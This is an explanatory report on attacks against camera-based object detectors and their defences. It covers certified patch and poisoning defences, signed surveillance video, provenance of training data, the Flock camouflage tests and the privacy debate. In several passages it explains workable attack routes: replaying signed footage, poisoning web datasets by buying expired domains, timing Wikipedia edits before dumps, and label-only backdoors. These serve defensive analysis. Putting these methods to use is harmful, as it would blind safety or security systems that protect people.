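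Most of the recent patch certificates are for classifiers. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains a sign classifier on images with the same masks that the defence will use. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, making each mask p + s − 1 pixels wide guarantees that at least one covers the patch. For example, a 5-pixel patch and masks starting 4 pixels apart require 8-pixel masks. Unlike ObjectSeeker, this defence requires the maximum patch size to be known in advance. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) guarantees a warning about harmful patches instead of a correct label, including for some images that the model misclassifies even without a patch.

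Video has received even less attention. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) calculated limits on safe perturbations for networks that process a sequence of frames, and noted that very few others had tried. *CertMask* (2025), a patch defence for images, still listed video models as future work.

### Guarantees against poisoned data

Certificates for poisoned data guarantee a limit on how much tampering with the training set can change a model's predictions. One approach trains many models on small random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. Suppose 5 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and each model trains on 5% of the data. About 77% of the models then train on no poisoned examples. If 80% of the models would vote "car" without poisoning, at least 57% still do with it, which is a majority, so the prediction can't change.

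Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine such sampling with random noise in the images and labels. Their proof can cover changes to the training data and a trigger in the test image at the same time.

Sampling alone would do little against the backdoor triggered by a person under an umbrella, which required changing 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images. 77% of the models would avoid all of those images only if each model trained on no more than about 17 images, which is far too few for a detector.

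Two other methods analyse the training process. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits on the effect of poisoned data. Its certificates are reliable, but it may fail to certify a model that is safe. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids such failures by solving the problem exactly, but exact methods usually become very slow as models grow. Both are general methods, not developed specifically for object detectors.

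### Patterns that cover the whole object

None of these certificates covers full-body camouflage. ObjectSeeker's proof doesn't apply because, as with patch filters, removing the pattern would remove most of the car and leave too little to detect. The change is also too large for median smoothing. Repainting a car that fills 100 × 50 pixels, with an average change of 0.3 in each colour value, gives a total change of about 37 in L2 norm, roughly 100 times the limit in the COCO experiment.

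*CertVLA* (August 2026) uses masks to protect models that control robots. It has the same limitation as ObjectSeeker, because its proof assumes that the patch is limited in size and that at least one mask can remove it completely.

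## Records of where footage and training data came from

The defences described so far check a picture, a dataset or a model for signs of tampering. Provenance instead provides a verifiable record of where footage or training data came from and what has happened to it since. A camera can create this record by signing its video, and a developer can do so by logging the origin and history of every training image.

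### How a camera signs its video

Both kinds of record rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). Changing any part of the file gives a completely different code, and there is no known practical way to make another file with the same code. But an intruder who can replace a file may be able to replace its hash too. To prevent this, the camera creates a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key stored inside it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

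ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) sets out how to do this for surveillance video. ONVIF is an industry body whose standards let cameras and software from different makers work together. Compressed video consists of groups of frames, each starting with a complete picture called a key frame. For each group, the camera does the following:

1. Hash the key frame K to get H(K).
2. Hash each later frame F, then hash the result together with the key frame's hash, which gives H(H(K), H(F)).
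3. Hash the whole list of hashes to get one code for the group.
4. Add the hash of the previous group's key frame, a counter that rises by one each time, and the group's start and end times.
5. Sign all of this and insert it into the stream as extra data that video players ignore.

The extra data is small. At 30 frames a second, one 32-byte hash per frame adds 960 bytes a second, or about 0.4% of a 2-megabit-per-second stream. Signatures and certificates add a little more. A camera can leave out the list of frame hashes to save space, but then the software can't identify which frame in a group is wrong.

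The Swedish camera maker Axis (2026) gives each camera its own signing key and stores it in tamper-resistant hardware. The camera also sends a report, typically once an hour, that lets software confirm that the key is in that particular camera's hardware. Secure boot stops the camera from starting an operating system that Axis hasn't signed. This makes it harder for an intruder to install software that alters the picture before the camera signs it.

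### One frame altered, dropped or replayed

Suppose a group has 30 frames, or one second of video, and an intruder alters frame 12 after the camera has signed it. The checking software recomputes the group's code, which no longer matches. It then goes through the list of frame hashes, finds the mismatch at frame 12 and reports the video as not authentic. If the intruder also changes frame 12's entry in the list, the signature fails. Altering the key frame makes all 30 hashes fail, because each one depends on it. The check doesn't depend on the size of the change, so it would catch even the faintest stream-level perturbation.

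If the intruder drops frame 12 instead, the other 29 hashes still match and one entry in the list has no frame. ONVIF classes such video as "authentic" with missing parts. A lost network packet gives the same result as a deliberate cut, so the operator needs a rule for how many missing frames to accept. If the intruder drops the whole group, including its signature, the counter jumps and the next group links to a missing key frame. A cut at the end of a recording is harder to notice because there is no later group to reveal it.

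Replay is the hardest of these to detect. Inserting one old group between two new ones breaks both the counter and the link to the previous key frame. But if the intruder replays an hour of last night's video from the same camera, every signature is valid and every group after the first links correctly to the one before. The only signs are the old timestamps and, where the replay begins, a jump in the counter and one broken link. Software that has just restarted would miss both the jump and the broken link.

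Software monitoring a live stream should therefore compare the timestamps with a trusted clock and reject old video. ONVIF's list of checks doesn't include this comparison. That is reasonable for recordings used in court, which are always old, but it means that software making only the listed checks could accept old video as live. Neither ONVIF nor Axis reports testing attempts to forge or replay a signed feed, so these conclusions are based only on the design.

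### Where the check has to happen

Camera makers present signed video mainly as a way to protect evidence. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on* describes a workflow in which a media player checks the recording some time after the event. Signing doesn't protect an object detector that reads the live stream unless other software checks the signatures first. A failed check also has to raise its own alarm, because the detector would find nothing to report in forged footage of an empty car park.

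The check is also delayed, because the signature for a group arrives only after the group ends. ONVIF recommends splitting any group longer than five seconds. The operator can delay the video until the signature arrives, or let the detector raise alarms immediately and confirm them a few seconds later.

The signature check must also run on a machine that the intruder doesn't control. In the attack by Hasan and colleagues that erased pedestrians, the intruder had broken into the computer beside the camera. If that computer checked the signatures, the intruder could switch the check off or alter the frames after they passed it.

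ONVIF overstates the protection when it tells lawyers and police that signing proves video is "unaltered since it left the camera sensor". Its specification guarantees only that nobody has altered the video since the camera transmitted it, and software inside the camera processes the picture before it is signed. The specification also leaves some supporting data in the stream unhashed, and states that some of this data can affect how the video looks.

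### What manufacturers have adopted

ONVIF first published its signing specification in December 2024 and revised it in June 2026. Products can't yet claim to conform to it because the ONVIF add-on that sets the requirements for products is still a release candidate, with the final version due at the end of 2026. The add-on covers live video in two common formats, H.264 and H.265, but not sound. ONVIF has also published its signing and checking code so that manufacturers can start work.

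Axis already sells cameras with its own version of signed video, but its *Signed video* page for developers states that the feature is off by default. Neither ONVIF nor Axis says how many installed cameras sign their video.

Outside surveillance, the main standard is C2PA (2026), which defines signed records called Content Credentials for photos, video and other files. For a video file, software hashes everything except a list of excluded parts, such as the record itself. It also hashes the position of each main part so that nobody can rearrange them undetected. Irdeto, which sells video security, describes how C2PA signs live streams in segments of one to ten seconds.

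C2PA offers two ways to record where streamed video came from, both covered in documents from the Streaming Video Technology Alliance. *VSI/EMSG Validation* explains a method in which the stream starts with a full record and a set of temporary keys, so each later segment needs only a small signature. *Manifest Box Validation* covers the other, in which every segment carries a full record and identifies the segment before it. The C2PA and ONVIF standards may eventually work together, since ONVIF has joined C2PA as a liaison member, according to Euro Security's *ONVIF and the C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video*.

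### Stolen keys, re-encoding and old cameras

Anyone who steals a camera's private key can sign forged video that passes every check. Giving each camera its own key limits the damage to the camera whose key was stolen. Stealing the key that a manufacturer uses to certify its cameras would be much worse, because the thief could create valid identities for cameras that don't exist.

Replacing a stolen key doesn't fully solve the problem. Certificates expire while old recordings remain useful, so ONVIF recommends checking that a certificate was valid on the claimed recording date. But a thief can date a forged video to before the theft. A time-stamp from an independent service, which C2PA supports, would show that a genuine recording existed by a certain date.

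Re-encoding is a more common problem. The hashes cover the compressed data, so if a recorder compresses the video again to save space, the signatures can no longer verify it, even if the picture looks the same. The check therefore has to come before any resizing for the detector. Users can export part of a recording and still verify it, provided the software copies the compressed data unchanged and keeps the signatures. Axis warns developers to make sure their recording and export software doesn't discard the signatures.

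Older cameras may be unable to sign their video. A separate encoder can sign it, but this protects the video only after it reaches the encoder. In a system that mixes old and new cameras, an intruder can strip the signatures from a new camera's stream so that it looks like ordinary unsigned video. ONVIF acknowledges that this is easy and doesn't try to prevent it. An operator can detect it by listing the cameras that should sign and treating unsigned video from any of them as a fault.

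### A record for every training image

Developers can apply the same idea to training data. A useful record might look like this for one invented image:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Camera 14, north car park, 3 March 2026, 14:05 | Find other images from the same place |
| Licence | Operator's own footage, training permitted | Show who supplied the image and on what terms |
| Labeller | Annotator 27, checked by annotator 9 | Find other labels by the same person |
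| Version | 3, after a correction to one box | Restore an earlier version |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the image and its labels | Detect later changes |

The hash needs to cover the labels as well as the image. The umbrella attack changed only the labels of 1,779 COCO images, so hashes of the images alone would all have matched.

Recording who labelled each image helps against labels that were false from the start, which a hash of the labels can't detect. If 50 annotators had shared those 1,779 images at random, one dishonest annotator would have received only about 36, far fewer than the attack used. If a checker found a few suspicious labels by that person, the record would identify all of that person's other labels for review.

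### Web images that change after listing

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to publish the pictures themselves. Developers may download the pictures years after the curators chose them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could exploit this delay by buying a website's domain name after its owner stops paying for it, then putting new pictures at the old addresses.

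For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To test the effect, 1,000 images were replaced in a copy of the dataset, and a model similar to CLIP was trained on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts, although the poisoned images made up only 0.00025% of the dataset and kept their original captions.

They also bought expired domains that ten datasets linked to and recorded requests for the missing pictures, without supplying any poisoned ones. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs of real attacks in two of the datasets and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a domain trader and returned advertisements.

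Hashes stop this attack if the curators publish one for each image when they list it. The download software hashes every image it receives and discards any that doesn't match. But many harmless changes also cause a mismatch. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would discard 62% of the images still available. Hashes that ignore small changes would save many of these images, but attackers can design images to fool such hashes.

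Publishing hashes is also useless if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. After they reported the problem, six datasets adopted hashes for their images. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download tool.

Surveillance developers who train on their own footage can avoid the problem by storing the files and hashing them on arrival. They may still be exposed through pre-trained weights if the supplier trained the model on web images.

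### Using records to find poison

Records of origin can also help a developer find poisoned data already in a dataset. NIST's (2025) guide to attacks on machine learning describes an early filter that excludes a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. One image among thousands rarely changes accuracy measurably, but a developer with a record of sources can test all the images from one source together.

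Suppose 40 suppliers each provide 500 vehicle pictures, and one of them mislabels 300 tanks as trucks. Those errors make up only 1.5% of the dataset but 60% of that supplier's pictures. The developer could train the detector 40 times, leaving out a different supplier each time, and see whether accuracy on trusted test images improves. This test would miss a well-made backdoor, which barely affects accuracy on clean images. An attacker could also spread the poisoned pictures across several suppliers.

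*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) is one of several papers that propose using records of data's origin to prevent poisoning. The clearest experimental support for such records is indirect and comes from statistical filters that need a small set of clean examples for comparison. AutoDetect, for example, used 99 clean vehicle pictures. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that a single poisoned example in the supposedly clean set could make a leading poisoning detector useless.

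*SAGE* (2026) summarises what appear to be the same tests. Five defences failed when less than 1% of their supposedly clean set was poisoned, and one did worse than guessing with a single poisoned image among 100. If 0.5% of a dataset is poisoned, 100 images chosen at random will include at least one poisoned image about 39% of the time. With 1,000 images, the chance is over 99%.

A defence can also lose accuracy when its clean set is small. *SAGE* cites one whose accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as its clean set shrank from 20% of the training data towards 0.5%. Signed footage from the operator's own cameras could provide a larger set from a known source. The experiments measured the damage from a contaminated set but did not test how often provenance records would prevent that damage.

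Records are also useful after an attack. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces a model's error during use back to the training examples that caused it. The dataset record could then show who supplied those examples and which other models used them.

### Official guidance on training data

NIST recommends provenance and integrity checks alongside access controls and data cleaning. It suggests applying these checks to datasets after they have been cleaned, and warns that cleaning works less well against stealthy attacks that poison only a small share of the data. It also cites research showing that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. This is a good reason to record where data came from, since those records provide information that the images alone may not.

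The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published more detailed advice with the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cyber agency CISA, and the national cyber security centres of Britain and New Zealand. They recommend that organisations:

- keep a signed log of data changes to which people can add entries but not alter old ones;
- sign the original data and have each person who changes it sign the new version;
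- store permanently resized or cropped images as new entries;
- check the database's certificate before every training run, and stop if the check fails;
- check hashes when downloading data, and discard anything that doesn't match;
- consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data.

The agencies also recommend signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. They advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly, because it has no trusted original version to hash. The advice is sensible, but the agencies don't quantify how much it reduces poisoning. Supplier certificates are probably the weakest item on the list, since an honest supplier can certify data without knowing that someone has poisoned it.

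### Attacks that pass every check

A valid signature or hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed or hashed it. Several attacks do their damage before then.

| Attack | Why the check passes | How the record can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch, camouflage or flickering light | The camera signs whatever it films | Investigators can trust the recording |
| Photograph or screen in front of the lens | The camera signs the false scene | It identifies the camera and the time |
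| False label | The annotator enters it before anyone hashes the data | It leads to the annotator's other labels |
| Picture poisoned before collection | The hash preserves the poisoned version | It leads to other pictures from the same source |
| Backdoor in purchased weights | The supplier signs the model with the backdoor inside | It shows which systems use the same weights |

Training data can be poisoned before any record of it is made, as in an example from Carlini and colleagues. Wikipedia regularly publishes downloadable copies of its articles, and an attacker can predict roughly when each article will be copied. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the website minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles. A hash of the published copy would not reveal these edits, because it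 can only show whether the copy has changed since the hash was made.

The same could happen with footage from a camera that signs its video. An intruder who knew that an operator was collecting training video could repeatedly carry an unusual object past the lens. Every clip would have a valid signature, so the signatures would not prevent the attack. If the clips were labelled correctly, this would be a clean-label attack, which is harder to carry out.

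## Evidence from deployed cameras and government programmes

Outsiders can seldom test the software that deployed cameras run, so little is known about how well attacks work on them. In 2026, the cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen and the artist Simon Weckert publicly demonstrated patterns meant to confuse surveillance cameras. The table lists their claims, graded by who checked them.

| Claim | Who checked it | Strength of the evidence |
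|---|---|---|
| Patterns fooled 11 open-source detectors | Swearingen, in digital tests | Plausible, since published attacks do much the same, but unconfirmed |
| A Flock camera didn't register a patterned car at Def Con | Swearingen, at a public event | Weak, because it was a single test |
| A Flock camera failed to react to a patterned car in a later film | The film-makers, working with Swearingen | Fairly good that it happened, weak on how often and why |
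| A shirt hid a person from the detector YOLO | A reporter who tried it | Good for that camera and detector only |

### The patterned car

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles so software can read their licence plates. It has sold more than 120,000 of them to about 6,000 US police departments, according to Mother Jones' *Flock execs are taking credit for catching bad cops now* (2026).

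On 7 August 2026, Swearingen's team drove a patterned 2009 Toyota Yaris past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The camera recorded the Yaris but apparently didn't classify it as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026). TechCrunch published the original report, and TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) repeats Swearingen's statement that the test proved the pattern effective, but Carscoops stresses that this was a single test.

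The video company Donut Media, which had worked with Swearingen on the car, released a film of its tests in September. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen says the camera saves no photo when its confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the car when its bodywork was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera stopped reacting to the car only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

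The film therefore weakens the original claim. The August reports described a wrapped car but did not mention covered windows. Covering the windows also removes a feature that a detector may use to recognise a car, so plain vinyl over the same areas might have had some of the same effect. Carscoops mentions no such comparison. In digital tests by Du and colleagues, even random patterns on car roofs lowered objectness.

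The team also kept changing the car until the camera failed, and Carscoops doesn't report how many passes this took. If the camera misses an ordinary car on 10% of passes, ten passes would include at least one miss about 65% of the time, even if the pattern did nothing. Three misses in three passes, with the car kept the same between them, would happen by chance only once in 1,000 such tests, so a few repeat passes would have been much better evidence.

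The team could apparently also see the camera's confidence scores. This black-box access gave it another advantage over a driver on a public road, who gets no feedback.

The claim about 11 open-source detectors comes from about 31 million tests that Swearingen ran. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that these tests were digital. Swearingen told the magazine that a pattern that beats one model often fails on others, and that the search for one that works on many models continues. Different patterns may therefore have beaten different detectors. TechSpot reports that the 11 include software used in systems associated with Flock, but a supplier may have retrained an open-source model on its own footage, which could change how the model responds to the patterns.

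Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their models on them. This also prevents other researchers from checking the results.

Flock doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the test. Mother Jones reports that for part of August, the company's press office sent journalists an automatic reply saying its media team was taking a break.

### The shirt

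Weckert designed a shirt in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a square and underground station in Berlin. In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter describes standing before a camera whose software drew a box labelled "person". The box disappeared both times the reporter held up the shirt and came back when the reporter moved it away.

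This is better evidence than the Def Con test because an outsider saw the effect appear and disappear. But a large piece of cloth held in front of someone also hides much of the body, and the article doesn't mention a test with an ordinary shirt.

In *Digital Camouflage*, the artist Weckert (2026) reports testing the shirt on YOLO, warns that results vary with the model, distance, angle and lighting, and makes no claim about any police system. Weckert cites the clothing study by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in which clothes designed for an ordinary detector usually fooled it but rarely fooled an adversarially trained one. The shirt's success against YOLO is therefore believable, but it is weak evidence that the shirt would fool the Berlin cameras, whose manufacturer the authorities have not named.

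Even a pattern that works today may stop working after a software update. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) makes this point about clothing sold for that purpose. He worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing.

### Ordinary errors in service

A missed car is evidence of an attack only if the camera rarely misses ordinary cars. No independent measurement of how often Flock's cameras miss cars seems to be public. The trade publication IPVM, which has tested plate readers from several of Flock's competitors, writes that it repeatedly offered to pay full price for Flock products to test and that Flock blocked the purchases.

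The error rates that journalists quote measure false alerts and plate reading, not vehicle detection. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of stolen-car alerts were false, and a report from Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read only 29% of plates correctly. Both figures are second-hand. A camera that misreads a plate has still detected the car, so the Roseville figure doesn't measure how often cameras miss vehicles.

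The Los Angeles figure doesn't either, and a system that reads plates very accurately could still produce it. Suppose 10,000 cars pass a camera and ten of them are stolen. If the system flags nine of the stolen cars and four others, 31% of its alerts are false, even though it wrongly flagged only four of the 9,990 cars that weren't stolen.

Some false alerts don't involve a misread plate. In July 2026, police stopped a journalist who was test-driving a Range Rover Sport and held the car for 90 minutes, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026). The system had matched its plate to a missing one that began and ended with the same characters. In what seems to be a related case, the police record left out the two small digits in the middle of the missing plate. A Flock representative, whose remarks appear in SoylentNews' *On Flock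 License Plate Tracking Cameras*, said the software had correctly found the characters it was given. Flock reports partial matches because police want them, and it expects officers to check the full plate.

Cameras can also lose images through ordinary faults. A group of hackers removed a Flock camera from a roadside and gave its data to Wired and 404 Media. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) summarises the findings. In about 21 days of activity, the camera photographed more than 50,000 vehicles and produced 1.6 million images. It also logged 27,000 errors because it had run out of storage for full-resolution images, and it sometimes cropped bumper stickers as if they were plates.

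If each storage error lost one image, the camera lost about 1.7% of its images. With about 32 images per vehicle, these errors alone would rarely lose every image of a car. Outages could be more serious. The software logs a message every two minutes while the camera is running, so 21 full days should produce 15,120 messages. The logs contain just over 12,000, so the camera may have been down for up to a fifth of that time, unless the logs are incomplete. One damaged or badly placed camera may not be typical, but a car that passed during an outage would have gone unrecorded even without an adversarial pattern.

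The volume of data makes a deliberate attack even harder to notice. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* reports that 293 plate readers in Oakland made 638 million reads in 2025. An error rate of one read in 1,000 would produce about 1,750 errors a day.

### Defences in government and industry programmes

In the early 2020s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded research on defences against deceptive inputs through its GARD programme. The programme's best-known public products are tools for testing attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches that Liu and colleagues used to test their SAC filter. These help researchers compare defences but don't measure the security of installed cameras. A later DARPA programme, SABER, aims to test military AI systems under more realistic conditions, though the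 military has good reason to keep any weaknesses secret.

SINTRA, a European industrial research project, develops monitoring systems for airports, harbours and shops. It protects the whole system instead of relying on one robust model. SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026) describes these main choices:

- require a detection to persist over several frames before raising an alarm;
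- combine cameras with other sensors, such as microphones and vibration sensors on a fence;
- compare what the cameras see with records, such as which trucks have permission to leave;
- give less weight to a sensor that freezes or seems to replay old data;
- have a person confirm important alarms.

The report recommends testing with adaptive attacks but gives no attack results, so it is evidence of what engineers chose but not of how well those choices work.

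Combining sensors is probably the most useful defence against adversarial patterns. Suppose an intruder's clothing fools each of two cameras 80% of the time, and a vibration sensor misses 10% of intruders. If these failures were independent, the intruder would evade all three sensors only 6.4% of the time. Two cameras running the same detector would often fail together, but the vibration sensor would still limit the chance of evasion to about 8%.

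Requiring several detections before raising an alarm is less suitable because, although it prevents a single altered frame from causing a false alarm, it can make hiding easier. If an alarm requires detections in 15 of 25 frames, an attacker has to suppress detections in only 11. SINTRA's tracker, ByteTrack, partly compensates by using low-confidence boxes to continue following an object. That helps if the detector has already found the car clearly, but not if the car is camouflaged from the moment it appears.

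Two other recommendations are doubtful. The report suggests raising the confidence needed for an alarm when the system suspects an attack. This would reduce false alarms, but a car detected with a confidence of 0.6 would no longer trigger an alarm if the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.7. The report also recommends defensive distillation, a training method that makes a model's output less sensitive to small changes in its input, but Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers could defeat it.

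GuardAI, an EU-funded project, develops defences for drones, vehicles and other systems with limited computing power. Its first results appear in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026; version completed in January). The table covers the three camera defences most relevant to surveillance. All three tests used public datasets, not footage from installed cameras.

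| Defence | Test images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SaliSAM, which finds patches and fills them in | INRIA Person and PASCAL VOC photographs | Recovered 78–89% of successfully attacked INRIA images and 37–75% of VOC images |
| Infrared camera as a fallback | DroneVehicle aerial images with random noise | mAP of 20.3 with visible light, 27.5 with infrared and 28.4 with both |
| VisionGuard, which cleans images with a diffusion model | AID aerial photographs, for classification | Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 63.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 70.9% |

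SaliSAM needs no training and beat an existing filter in seven of eight tests. It also caused wrong predictions on 1.0% of clean INRIA images and 2.4% of clean VOC images, because it searches every image for a patch. The project plans to add a check that runs SaliSAM only when an attack seems likely.

The infrared result is weaker than it looks. Adding the visible-light camera raised mAP by less than one point over infrared alone, while precision fell from 66.5% to 51.8%, so almost half of the combined system's boxes were false. Random noise is also a weak test. A patch designed to fool both sensors suppressed detections in the combined system too.

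The GuardAI team rejected ordinary diffusion-based cleaning for drones because it took 214 seconds per high-resolution image on a small onboard computer. VisionGuard cut this to 7.6 seconds, and a smaller version to 3.1 seconds, but both are still far too slow for live video. Pikoulis and colleagues think VisionGuard resisted one adaptive attack partly because it masks the gradient, so a better-designed attack might succeed, as happened with earlier defences of this kind.

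The project also measured how easily patches disrupt a YOLOv5 detector on VisDrone drone footage. A plain grey square on the objects cut AP from 99.3 to 16.5. Much of this drop may have come from the square covering the objects, since it was 64 pixels wide and many objects in drone footage are smaller than that, so the result isn't good evidence that the patch deceived the detector. The score without the square is also suspiciously high for a difficult dataset, which suggests that the test scenes were easy or that the detector had already trained on them.

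### Real incidents

There seems to be no confirmed public case of someone using a computed pattern to escape a deployed surveillance system or poisoning such a system's training data. The known incidents involve damage to cameras or access to their data. People have damaged Flock cameras, and Mother Jones reports that a candidate for Congress allegedly shot some of them. Berkeley's police oversight board (Berkeley PAB, 2026) describes how a search setting in nearby Mountain View allowed more than 250 California agencies to run about 600,000 unauthorised searches. Mountain View's police chief shut down all 30 cameras.

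An earlier Def Con demonstration had the opposite aim to Swearingen's. *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* (Tom's Guide) describes clothing that plate readers mistook for licence plates. Such clothing could fill a database with false reads, but the designer developed it with open-source software and showed it openly.

The theft of the Flock camera may matter more for future attacks. Flock's servers read the plates, but the camera itself detects vehicles and people. Anyone who copies that detector from a stolen device could have white-box access to it and try patterns on it without driving past a camera.

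One possible reason for the lack of confirmed attacks is that few people have tried. For cars, the main reason so far is probably that a criminal can use a stolen plate, which is cheaper than a full-body wrap and attracts less attention from people.

Successful attacks could also go unnoticed. If Swearingen is right about the 75% threshold, a Flock camera may save no photo of a car it fails to recognise, leaving no record of the mistake. An evader could be hard to find even by looking for cars that appear at the first and third cameras on a road but not at the second. If the second camera misses 5% of ordinary traffic, 10,000 cars would produce about 500 such gaps, and the evader would add only one. Recording continuous video beside a few plate readers and having people count the missed cars would give a baseline miss rate.

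Poisoning would be even harder to recognise, because a vehicle missed through a backdoor looks like any other detection error. Police forces, armies and suppliers also have reasons to keep successful attacks secret. The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that poisoning hasn't happened, weaker than it is for attacks that use conspicuous patterns on cars.

### Privacy and public safety

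Supporters see these patterns as a way to refuse surveillance that nobody asked them to accept. Swearingen calls privacy "a fundamental right", wants people to be able to "opt out of being tracked", and felt uneasy about attending a protest where cameras might identify participants. Weckert describes the shirt as a visible sign of dissent, not a tool for evading the police, and argues that cities shouldn't rely on systems that outsiders can't test.

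Police have abused licence plate reader data. EFF's *Flock Safety's Feature Updates Cannot Make Automated License Plate Readers Safe* (2025) describes a Texas sheriff's office that searched data from more than 83,000 cameras for a woman suspected of managing her own abortion. SlashGear reports that a police chief in Kansas looked up an ex-girlfriend's plate 164 times in four months.

If plate readers help police find stolen cars or kidnappers, a pattern that hides a protester's car could also hide a kidnapper's. Police supporters call the readers a "force multiplier" for short-staffed departments and credit them with reducing violent crime. Flock has published a study crediting its technology with helping to solve 10% of reported US crime, although BGR's *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras* notes that critics, including the company's own researchers, have disputed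 such claims. The law may also limit use of the patterns. Writing for Bitdefender, Graham Cluley points out that hiding a licence plate is illegal and asks whether a pattern on the bodywork is legal.

For now, a patterned car may give its driver less privacy than an ordinary one. Flock's software lets police search by features such as colour and decals, so if a camera detects a car with an unusual wrap even once, police could easily find it again. People can also recognise such a car at a glance.

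Political limits on the cameras protect everyone who drives past, including people who would never wrap a car. Mother Jones reports that at least 56 US municipalities cancelled or rejected Flock contracts or switched off cameras in the first eight months of 2026, though many then turned to Flock's competitors.
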